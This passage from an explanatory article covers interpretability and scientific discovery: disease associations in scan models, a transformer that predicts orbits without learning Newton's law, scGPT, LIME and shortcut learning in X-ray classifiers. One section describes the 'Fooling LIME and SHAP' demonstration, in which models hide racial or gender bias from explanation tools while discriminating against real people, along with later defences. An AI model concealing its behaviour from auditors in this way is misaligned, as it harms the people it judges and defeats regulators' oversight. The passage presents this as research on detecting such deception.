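Another scan concept, I87, is the best candidate for something new to medicine. It was associated with 96 of the 141 outcomes, more than any other concept, and 73 of these associations held even at the Mayo Clinic. To locate its source in the body, the team masked small cubes of 15 scans and measured how far the concept's activation fell. The important areas were the spleen, the liver, the first part of the small intestine and the veins that connect the spleen and gut to the liver. I87 often occurs in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither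 gallbladder removal nor several known liver conditions fully explained its associations, and nobody yet knows what it is. By Murdoch and colleagues' definition, the finding is knowledge about the model and at most a clue about the body.

### Why a reproduced association may not be a cause

An association can appear in every hospital's data without being causal. Cirrhosis, for example, can lead to both liver cancer and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have cirrhosis. Half of these have ascites, and 10 per cent later develop liver cancer, whether or not they have ascites. Among the other 9,000, 500 have ascites for other reasons, and 1 per cent of the 9,000 develop liver cancer, again regardless of ascites.

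| | With ascites | Without ascites |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cirrhosis who develop cancer | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Other patients who develop cancer | 5 of 500 | 85 of 8,500 |
| All patients who develop cancer | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 135 of 9,000 (1.5%) |

Cancer is almost four times as likely in patients with ascites as in those without it. Other hospitals with a similar mix of patients would find the same association, but draining the fluid would not prevent cancer. The association disappears when the analyst looks at patients with cirrhosis and patients without it separately.

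Holland and colleagues made this kind of comparison for all 4,463 associations, using a method called double machine learning. It fits the model

log(p / (1 − p)) = θT + r(W)

where T is the activation of the concept and W is a set of possible confounders. The function r can take almost any shape, and boosted decision trees learn it from the data. Other trees predict T from W. What remains after subtracting that prediction is the part of the concept that the confounders cannot account for, and the method tests whether this part still goes with the disease. The confounders were age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and up to ten other concepts associated with the same outcome.

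Of the 4,463 associations, 1,198 (26.8 per cent) survived in the original dataset. The scan concept for ascites lost 54 of its 68 associations, as expected if abdominal fluid is mostly a sign of another illness. The concept for cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver outcomes, including liver cancer. I87 kept 52 of its 96 associations.

A concept that survives the adjustment is not necessarily a cause either, because the method can only adjust for the concepts in W. The team left out of W any concept whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or more, since it might be a duplicate or a consequence of the tested concept, and adjusting for it could hide a real effect. But strong confounders often correlate strongly with the tested concept too, so this rule can exclude them. When the team tested an enlarged spleen as a predictor of liver cancer, the rule excluded liver disease,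 which had a correlation of 0.46 with an enlarged spleen. The association with liver cancer survived in all four cohorts, but it weakened when the team chose the confounders by hand and included cirrhosis. Holland and colleagues say that the results were sensitive to the 0.35 cut-off, which they had picked by inspection, and that knowledge of disease should guide such choices in future.

Treatment can also hide a real risk factor, as intensive care did for the asthmatic pneumonia patients. High LDL cholesterol is an established cause of heart disease, yet the concepts for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of it in these records. Holland and colleagues suggest that many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Someone who read the list of associations as a list of causes would have missed LDL cholesterol.

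Diagnosis dates also pose a difficulty, because a disease first recorded two years after a scan may already have been present on the day of the scan. In that case, the concept detected an existing illness rather than predicting a new one. That could still be valuable for screening, but it is poor evidence about what causes the illness.

### Comparing the concepts with published markers

To test whether the concepts added to existing medical knowledge, Holland and colleagues had an AI agent search 342,647 papers for markers of 21 diseases. The team could reconstruct 411 of these markers in its own data. For each disease, it compared up to ten of the strongest published markers with ten Glyph concepts. It chose both sets at the original hospital and tested them on patients from the first two held-out cohorts. The concepts reproduced more often than the published markers (64.8 per cent against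 41.2) and had a higher median odds ratio after adjustment for age, sex and race (1.31 against 1.16).

Adding the ten concepts to a model that already contained all the published markers for a disease raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gains were larger for some diseases, such as sepsis (0.673 to 0.706). For Alzheimer's disease, the AUROC went from 0.840 to 0.842, a difference well within chance, so abdominal scans and routine laboratory tests seem to add little information about Alzheimer's beyond the published markers.

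The comparison probably favours Glyph somewhat. Its concepts came from patients having abdominal scans at one of these hospitals, whereas many of the published markers came from other kinds of patients. Some of the reconstructed markers were approximations, and the prediction models filled in missing measurements with the average. The team also used clinical judgement to choose its ten concepts, excluding those that mainly reflected treatment, but ranked the published markers by odds ratio alone. A fairer comparison might be with a search that used diagnosis codes from the same hospital records. That search found 15,274 significant associations, 3.4 times as many as Glyph, but only 49.1 per cent of them reproduced among the other patients at the original hospital, compared with 69.3 per cent of Glyph's.

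Glyph has much stronger evidence that its associations are real, because its held-out cohorts included 26,976 patients and Goodfire's included 25. Goodfire's finding is easier to follow up, because it is a single claim about something a laboratory can measure in any blood sample, and a few hundred new samples would narrow the interval considerably. Neither study includes a test as direct as adding a compound to a dish of bacteria. Holland and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would fix the diagnostic criteria in advance and then follow patients over time. These studies would establish whether a concept such as I87 appears before the diseases it predicts, but researchers would have to work out what I87 is before they could learn whether it contributes to those diseases.

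## Predicting planetary orbits without learning Newton's law

Nobody knows what Glyph's concept I87 stands for, so nobody can check whether it captures something real about disease. Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because physicists already know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict planets' positions and then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. The network's predictions were almost perfect, but the laws of gravity the team recovered from it were nonsense.

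The test repeats the step from Johannes Kepler's ellipses to Isaac Newton's laws. In the early seventeenth century, Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted orbits very accurately, but they did not explain why planets move that way or help with other problems. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to falling objects and the tides.

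The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions either every week or every six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a position became a pair of tokens, like words in a sentence. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token.

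On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply predicting that the planet stays where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

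### Testing what the model assumes

Vafa and colleagues based their test on how a model learns a new task from a few examples. A few examples never determine the answer in every other case, so the result also depends on which patterns the model tends to learn, which researchers call its inductive bias. A transformer that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to learn patterns that fit it.

In Newton's theory, the present state of a solar system determines its future. The state, s, consists of the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities. The team created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, y = w · s, with a new set of weights w. They fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset, training it a little further on the new task, and then had it predict y for other orbits.

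Suppose one record gives a planet's position every week and another gives it every six months, but both end with the planet in the same place, moving at the same velocity around the same star. The states are identical, so y must be too, whatever the weights are. A model that worked out the state would give the two records similar answers in all 100 tasks. The transformer often gave different answers for very similar states, and it often gave similar answers when the states were very different.

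### Five wrong laws of gravity

The team also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. The true law is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. To find out which law the predictions followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

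| | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance. Under these formulas, the strongest possible force is less than twice the weakest, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The sun's actual pull on each kilogram of Neptune is about 1/900 of its pull on each kilogram of the Earth, because Neptune is about 30 times as far away.

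The transformer doesn't necessarily compute these formulas. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when nothing simple fits well, so the differences between the five formulas mainly show that the predictions follow no common law. Symbolic regression was able to recover Newton's law in all five galaxies when the team applied it to the predictions of a simple method, which was given the true states and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases.

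That comparison is not quite fair, because the simple method was given the masses, while the transformer had to infer them. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path around a heavy star, so the path gives almost no information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by adding two known forces from each test system to the training data. Two further results suggest that the missing masses were not the main problem. The predictions for our own solar system were still poor after the team removed the effect of the masses by rescaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), which is still wrong, although the force does at least weaken with distance.

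Large language models did little better in a smaller experiment. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had been trained on a great deal of text about Newton.

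### Why the model could do without the law

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well without learning the underlying theory. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training had rewarded the networks for distinguishing boards only when the difference affected the next move. Similarly, a network can predict orbits without computing forces if it can continue a curve.

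The Othello results also show a limitation of the test. One score measured whether a fine-tuned model gave the same answer for identical boards, and another whether it gave different answers for different boards. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one with no such training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Yet the game-trained transformer learned to tell which colour had more pieces much more accurately, at 95.6 per cent against 75.4. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the test did not detect. Across the five types of network, though, better scores tended to go with better performance on new tasks.

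### Does interpretation reach the world?

Posner and colleagues treat the orbit study as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. Interpreting a trained model can reveal only what it learned, and ordinary training rewards only prediction. They conclude that the main obstacle to discovery is that models often contain no genuine mechanism to find, rather than that models are hard to interpret. Training therefore has to introduce the explanatory structure.

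Posner and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and explanation with a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, a person can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both predictions are equally good, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round. Posner and colleagues want models built from reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some entities and a rule for how they change. A model should account for as many observations as possible with as few mechanisms as possible, as gravity does by covering apples, moons and tides with one rule. They have proposed this approach but have not yet shown a working system that has discovered anything.

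Interpretability can teach us about the world even though, as they observe, it is about the model. A thermometer reading is strictly a fact about the thermometer, but people use it to learn about the air because they know how the two are connected. The disagreement is over whether training connects a model's internal workings to the world closely enough. Vafa and colleagues found no such connection for gravity, and they had to interpret the model to find this out, since its accuracy alone would have suggested that it had learned Newton's law.

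### Recovering forces by changing the training

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) supports Posner and colleagues' advice about training, but shows that the general type of network did not cause the failure. Liu and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, because a transformer starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated. Even in Vafa and colleagues' trained model, the best linear fit predicted a bin's location from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to past positions during training, to keep small errors from building up and sending the predicted planet into the sun. Finally, they limited how many past positions the model could see.

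The limit matters because Newton's laws need only the two most recent positions. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

Here r is the position and a is the acceleration due to gravity, −GM r / |r|³ for a star of mass M. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the star. For example, in a circular orbit with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet that was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0) would reach (1.020, 0.199) if it continued in a straight line. Gravity changes the horizontal coordinate by −0.04, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A model given only two positions has to calculate this correction, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

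Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of information in the network.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network encoded Newton's forces when trained on a short record and Kepler's ellipses when trained on a long one. The long record gave better predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between these models by accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at representing forces. That model would still have been useful, because planets do move in ellipses, and an astronomer in 1600 who extracted this from a network would have made a great discovery.

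The result is less impressive as a discovery of Newton's law. Every simulated star had the same value of GM, so the network never had to infer a star's mass, and two positions would not have been enough if GM had varied. Limiting the record to two positions also relied on a fact about Newton's theory that a scientist facing an unknown phenomenon might not have. The equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a linear combination of three positions, so any network that retains its two inputs and predicts the next position accurately will come close to passing a linear probe for the components of the force. The probe for the force's strength is better evidence, because strength is not a linear combination of positions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to know what to look for, and that the network does not output an equation.

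Researchers can recover Newton's law of gravity by building more physics into the model. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a graph neural network and then recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

### What biological models contain

Some models do learn real scientific concepts that nobody built into them. Posner and colleagues mention ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to it and found concepts that matched binding sites, where other molecules attach to a protein, and recurring structural patterns. The researchers could recognise these features because biologists already knew about them. The match shows that a network can learn true information about proteins by being trained on prediction, but it does not show that researchers could have identified the same concepts without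 the earlier biology.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, went a step further and turned a model's internal structure into a separate tool. scGPT is a foundation model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Blood cells develop from stem cells along several branches, leading for example to red cells or to the lymphocytes of the immune system. Kendiukhov took fixed weight matrices from scGPT's early, middle and late layers and applied them to x, a list of 1,200 numbers describing a cell:

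f(x) = [xA_early − xA_middle, xA_middle − xA_late]

This gave 2,400 numbers that record how the cell's representation changes through the network. A small adaptor then reduced them to ten, arranged so that the distance between two cells matched the number of developmental steps between them.

The tool was better than its competitors at putting cells in developmental order. Across 88 tests on people whose cells were not used to train it, its ordering had a correlation of 0.44 with the known stages, compared with 0.33 for the next-best established method, Palantir. These figures ignore direction, so a backwards ordering, from mature cells to stem cells, counts as a success. With direction included, the tool's correlation fell to 0.25. In sorting cells into types, the tool was best at separating two kinds of T cell (AUROC 0.867), but Palantir or the raw gene data did better on some other measures.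 The structure also failed to transfer to a small independent set of lung cells.

The adaptor learned its distances from an existing chart of blood development, so part of the structure came from biologists and not from scGPT. The chart may also have helped the tool in the comparison with Palantir, which infers an order from the cells themselves. However, a small network trained directly on the gene data was worse at separating closely related cell types, which suggests that scGPT contributed something. The work is therefore good evidence that a predictive model can contain usable biological structure, although biologists already knew this structure.

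The same model looks much less informative about which genes control which others. In a transformer, attention determines how strongly the representation of one input draws on each of the others. In an earlier analysis of scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that attention mostly reflected co-expression, meaning that the genes tend to be active in the same cells. Strong attention between two genes is therefore weak evidence that one regulates the other, because a third gene may switch both of them on, in which case disabling one would leave the other unaffected. Simple measures of individual genes were better than attention at predicting what happens when researchers disturb a gene. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoders found over 107,000 interpretable concepts in the two models, but only 6.2 per cent of the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or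 off) produced responses specific to the genes they regulate.

So scGPT seems to contain information about cell development but very little about gene regulation. Its training may explain why, since a model can predict gene activity in undisturbed cells quite well from co-expression, just as the orbit model could predict positions without using forces.

### When a finding about a model supports a claim about the world

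Allen and colleagues' requirement that the model capture the data and the analysis capture the model is a good starting point. But accurate prediction is not enough by itself, since the orbit model predicted almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. In an even stranger example, *The digital sphinx* (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, but it was "biologically meaningless" and taught nothing about either animal.

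The description of the model also has to be faithful, not just plausible. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders can all produce convincing explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to their emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives. The minimum test is a comparison with an untrained network, because a concept that appears just as clearly there is not something the model has learned.

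An explanation of a model can be faithful without being complete. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to more immediate safety work, and that a full account of a network's mechanisms was no longer its main aim. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A scientist usually needs a correct answer to a narrower question, such as whether predicted forces fall with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues could answer that question without tracing every calculation in the transformer.

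A finding should also hold when the model is retrained on slightly different data, as Murdoch and colleagues advise. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, add that an explanation of a disease is more likely to reflect the disease itself if several independent models agree on it. The orbit model did badly by this standard, since its apparent law changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share the same misleading data, as the pneumonia models did when they learned the asthma pattern.

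Meeting these conditions can establish that an association exists in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2024) treats a suitable interpretation as an estimate, with a margin of error, of some property of the distribution that produced the data. But even perfect knowledge of that distribution may not reveal what causes what, as with the flagpole and its shadow. A causal claim needs an experiment, or an assumption that scientists can defend on other grounds. For two co-expressed genes, scientists can test for causation by switching one off and measuring the other. The proposed link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease still needs evidence of this kind.

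### Having AI write the scientific model

Another approach avoids black-box models by having AI write a model that people can read. In *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (2026), Stefania Druga presents AutoSim, in which AI coding agents write a simulation program, run it, compare the output with measurements and revise the program. AutoSim searches for complete programs, whereas symbolic regression searches for a single formula. On 9 of 20 physical datasets, AutoSim had the lowest median error of the learned methods compared. Druga also read three of the programs by hand and identified the physical terms and numerical methods in each. Anthropic is supporting related work by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, and *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026) sets out their programme of constraining, building and interpreting such models.

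A readable program largely removes the problem of whether a description matches the model, because the program a scientist reads is the model that makes the predictions. A very long program could still be hard to follow. A readable program can also be false and still predict well. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles was readable, and astronomers used it to predict the positions of the planets for more than a thousand years. When AI agents succeed on familiar physics, the result is hard to judge because the language models behind them were probably trained on the relevant equations. A phenomenon with no known law would be a better test of discovery.

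The 13 scientists Druga interviewed wanted more than accuracy before they would trust such programs. They emphasised checking that the physics was plausible, tracking changes between versions and testing the program on independent data.

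## Explaining why a classifier saw a wolf

People who use ordinary classifiers often want reasons as well as accuracy too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave them LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for explaining single predictions of any black box. More than 21,000 papers had cited their work by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) in *Which LIME should I trust?*

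### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues define trusting a prediction as being willing to act on it. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, an explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what they know about flu.

Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. One sensible explanation does not justify that trust, because the next prediction may depend on something else. People usually rely on a test score, but a good score can hide a spurious cue, as it did with the asthmatic pneumonia patients. A spurious cue is an input that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the answer.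 A model that used the ID number would score well on held-out patients, and that score would overestimate how well it works in use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such overestimates are common. An explanation that listed the ID number would expose the problem.

### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It explains one prediction in four steps.

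1. Make many altered copies of the input. For text, LIME deletes words at random. For an image, it greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a short linear model that predicts the black box's output from the parts that remain. Its weights are the explanation.

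In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the original remain in the copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. For text, it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K words with an approximate method, then fits their weights by least squares.

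For example, an invented classifier sorts online posts into atheism and Christianity. It gives the post "Posting from church: God is love" a 0.70 probability of being about atheism. LIME would normally make thousands of copies of the post with words deleted, but six are enough to show the calculation. D² is the number of words deleted from a copy and σ² is 1.44, so each deletion halves the copy's weight.

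| Copy | Words left | Probability of atheism | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting from church God is love | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Posting church God love | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | from church God is love | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Posting from church is love | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 5 | from church is love | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Posting from God is | 0.70 | 0.25 |

With K set to 2, the best linear model is

g = 0.35 + 0.57 × Posting − 0.23 × God

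where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. For the full post g gives 0.69, very close to the classifier's 0.70. The explanation shows that the classifier chose atheism mainly because of the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion.

Ribeiro and colleagues found this fault in a real classifier, which classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. The word "Posting" came from the message headers. It appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group.

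"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME's descriptive accuracy on models simple enough to read, which used at most ten words for any prediction. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words these models used. But LIME's explanations cannot express some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out one patch at a time cannot reveal the reason.

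### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

To test whether explanations help people choose between models, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version of the religion classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to measure how well both versions worked elsewhere.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
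|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test score would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than guessing on the web pages. The participants were online workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for at most six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world.

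Some participants saw explanations from LIME, and others saw explanations from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. The posts were either random or selected so that their explanations covered as many of the important words as possible. Each of the four conditions had 100 participants. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and they did best with LIME and selected posts. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment does not measure how well people would have done without them. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection of posts and still missed its serious problems.

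In another experiment, online workers repaired the original classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each marked words in explanations of ten posts, and the team retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, producing 250 in the last round. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and, when the team selected the posts for coverage, removed about 200 words. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies the same idea to image classifiers, with users marking spurious concepts instead of words.

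### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was standing in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

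They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

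| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment tested whether people could spot a deliberately planted fault, though later papers sometimes retell it as the discovery of an accidental one. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, describes a model whose training images of wolves "happened to" include snow. The experiment had no control group, and some students might have thought of snow just because they looked at the same ten pictures twice.

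Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a better-controlled version. Participants studied a biased wolf and husky classifier's predictions, and some also saw maps of the pixels that had mattered most. They then predicted the classifier's answers on new pictures without any explanations. By the third session, people who had never seen a map were right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for those who had trained with the best kind of map. The study did not include LIME, but it makes the original result more believable. However, none of the six kinds of map helped people predict a model's answers on a more varied collection of pictures, half of which the model had misclassified.

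### Explanations that change with the sample

LIME picks its copies at random, so running it twice on the same input can produce different explanations. In the invented example, leaving out copy 5 would change the weight on "God" from −0.23 to −0.20, and leaving out copy 4 instead would change it to −0.30. A six-word post has only 64 possible copies, so LIME could try them all, but a long document or an image with many patches has too many to try.

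Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies count for little. Knab and colleagues nevertheless list instability among LIME's five main problems. How unstable the explanations are depends on the task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports that repeated explanations were very consistent for detecting faults in energy systems, but varied more for a neural network that predicted energy use, in cases near the boundary between two types of building. Researchers have proposed many better ways to choose the copies, but *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) concludes that these reduce the instability without eliminating it.

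More computing time can reduce random noise, but it cannot determine which kinds of copies to make. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) used several sampling schemes to explain 250 predictions of a model trained on US census records. Changing the scheme changed the weights in the explanations but had no comparable effect on how well the linear models matched the black box on new cases. The Rashomon effect therefore applies to explanations too, since two analysts could give different reasons for the same prediction and be unable to tell from the fit which of them was right.

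Many of the copies are also unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to five of the census features, 73 per cent of the resulting records described physically impossible people, such as those with negative capital gains. An explanation fitted to these records partly describes how the model treats people who could not exist.

In another of Burger's experiments, the simple models matched the black box least well near the case they were meant to explain. The mean squared difference between their probabilities and the black box's was 0.109 there, compared with 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. But Burger fitted these models without LIME's closeness weights and chose cases where the black box's probabilities were almost evenly divided, so LIME itself may do better.

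### Hiding a bias from the explanation

A dishonest developer can also exploit the difference between real cases and artificial copies. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people while showing no bias on the artificial cases that LIME uses to explain it. The demonstration models made every real decision by race or gender alone. On two datasets, one about reoffending and one about crime in US communities, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important in every held-out case. On German credit records, it did so in 91 per cent of cases. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, was somewhat harder to fool.

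This matters most when the person asking for the explanation doesn't control the model, such as a regulator examining a lender. An engineer checking their own classifier has no reason to deceive themselves. A regulator can also run a simpler test by comparing the model's decisions for real applicants of different races. Slack and colleagues' models would fail this test immediately, because their decisions about real applicants were still biased, even though the explanations didn't show it. But the test wouldn't show which features had caused a difference, and less extreme models would be harder to judge.

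Newer methods can resist the original attack. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) introduces a type of explanation that withstands certain attacks of this kind. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated the attack and tested AXE, a measure for judging explanations. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Both results concern a known attack, and a developer who knew which method the regulator used might find a new one.

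### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to recognise once someone points to it, but in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. For tasks such as estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

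The study covered several kinds of post hoc explanation, although not LIME. Methods that highlight pixels picked out a visible tag when the image contained one. But they often highlighted the tag even for sound models that ignored it, so an engineer could easily have raised a false alarm. When the images did not contain the cue, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

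Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants with no warning about spurious cues gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who had a warning, only one method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so somebody has to think of the concept first.

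The wolf experiment was easier because the snow was visible in the pictures and almost half of the students had already thought of it. Even so, at least 13 students named snow only after seeing the explanations. LIME can apparently draw attention to a cue that people have overlooked, if the cue is visible.

Collecting explanations across many examples may help people find less obvious cues. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) grouped the sounds that kept appearing in a classifier's explanations so that a person could review them together. This revealed that one classifier was using laughter to detect applause, although the researchers had chosen the recordings to control which sounds occurred together. *DEXTER* (2025), which describes in words what an image classifier relies on, reports that none of the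 five most important features for a standard model's "dog sled" class included a sled.

### X-ray models that relied on markings

Explanations did help expose a serious fault early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

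The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used a different method from LIME to map the pixels that had most influenced each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows that someone had added, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources.

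DeGrave and colleagues then checked the maps by swapping the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell about 280-fold for the ill one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

This check was needed because a map alone can be ambiguous. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, a feature can receive the same attribution in two models even though increasing the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Changing the image and running the model again avoids this problem.

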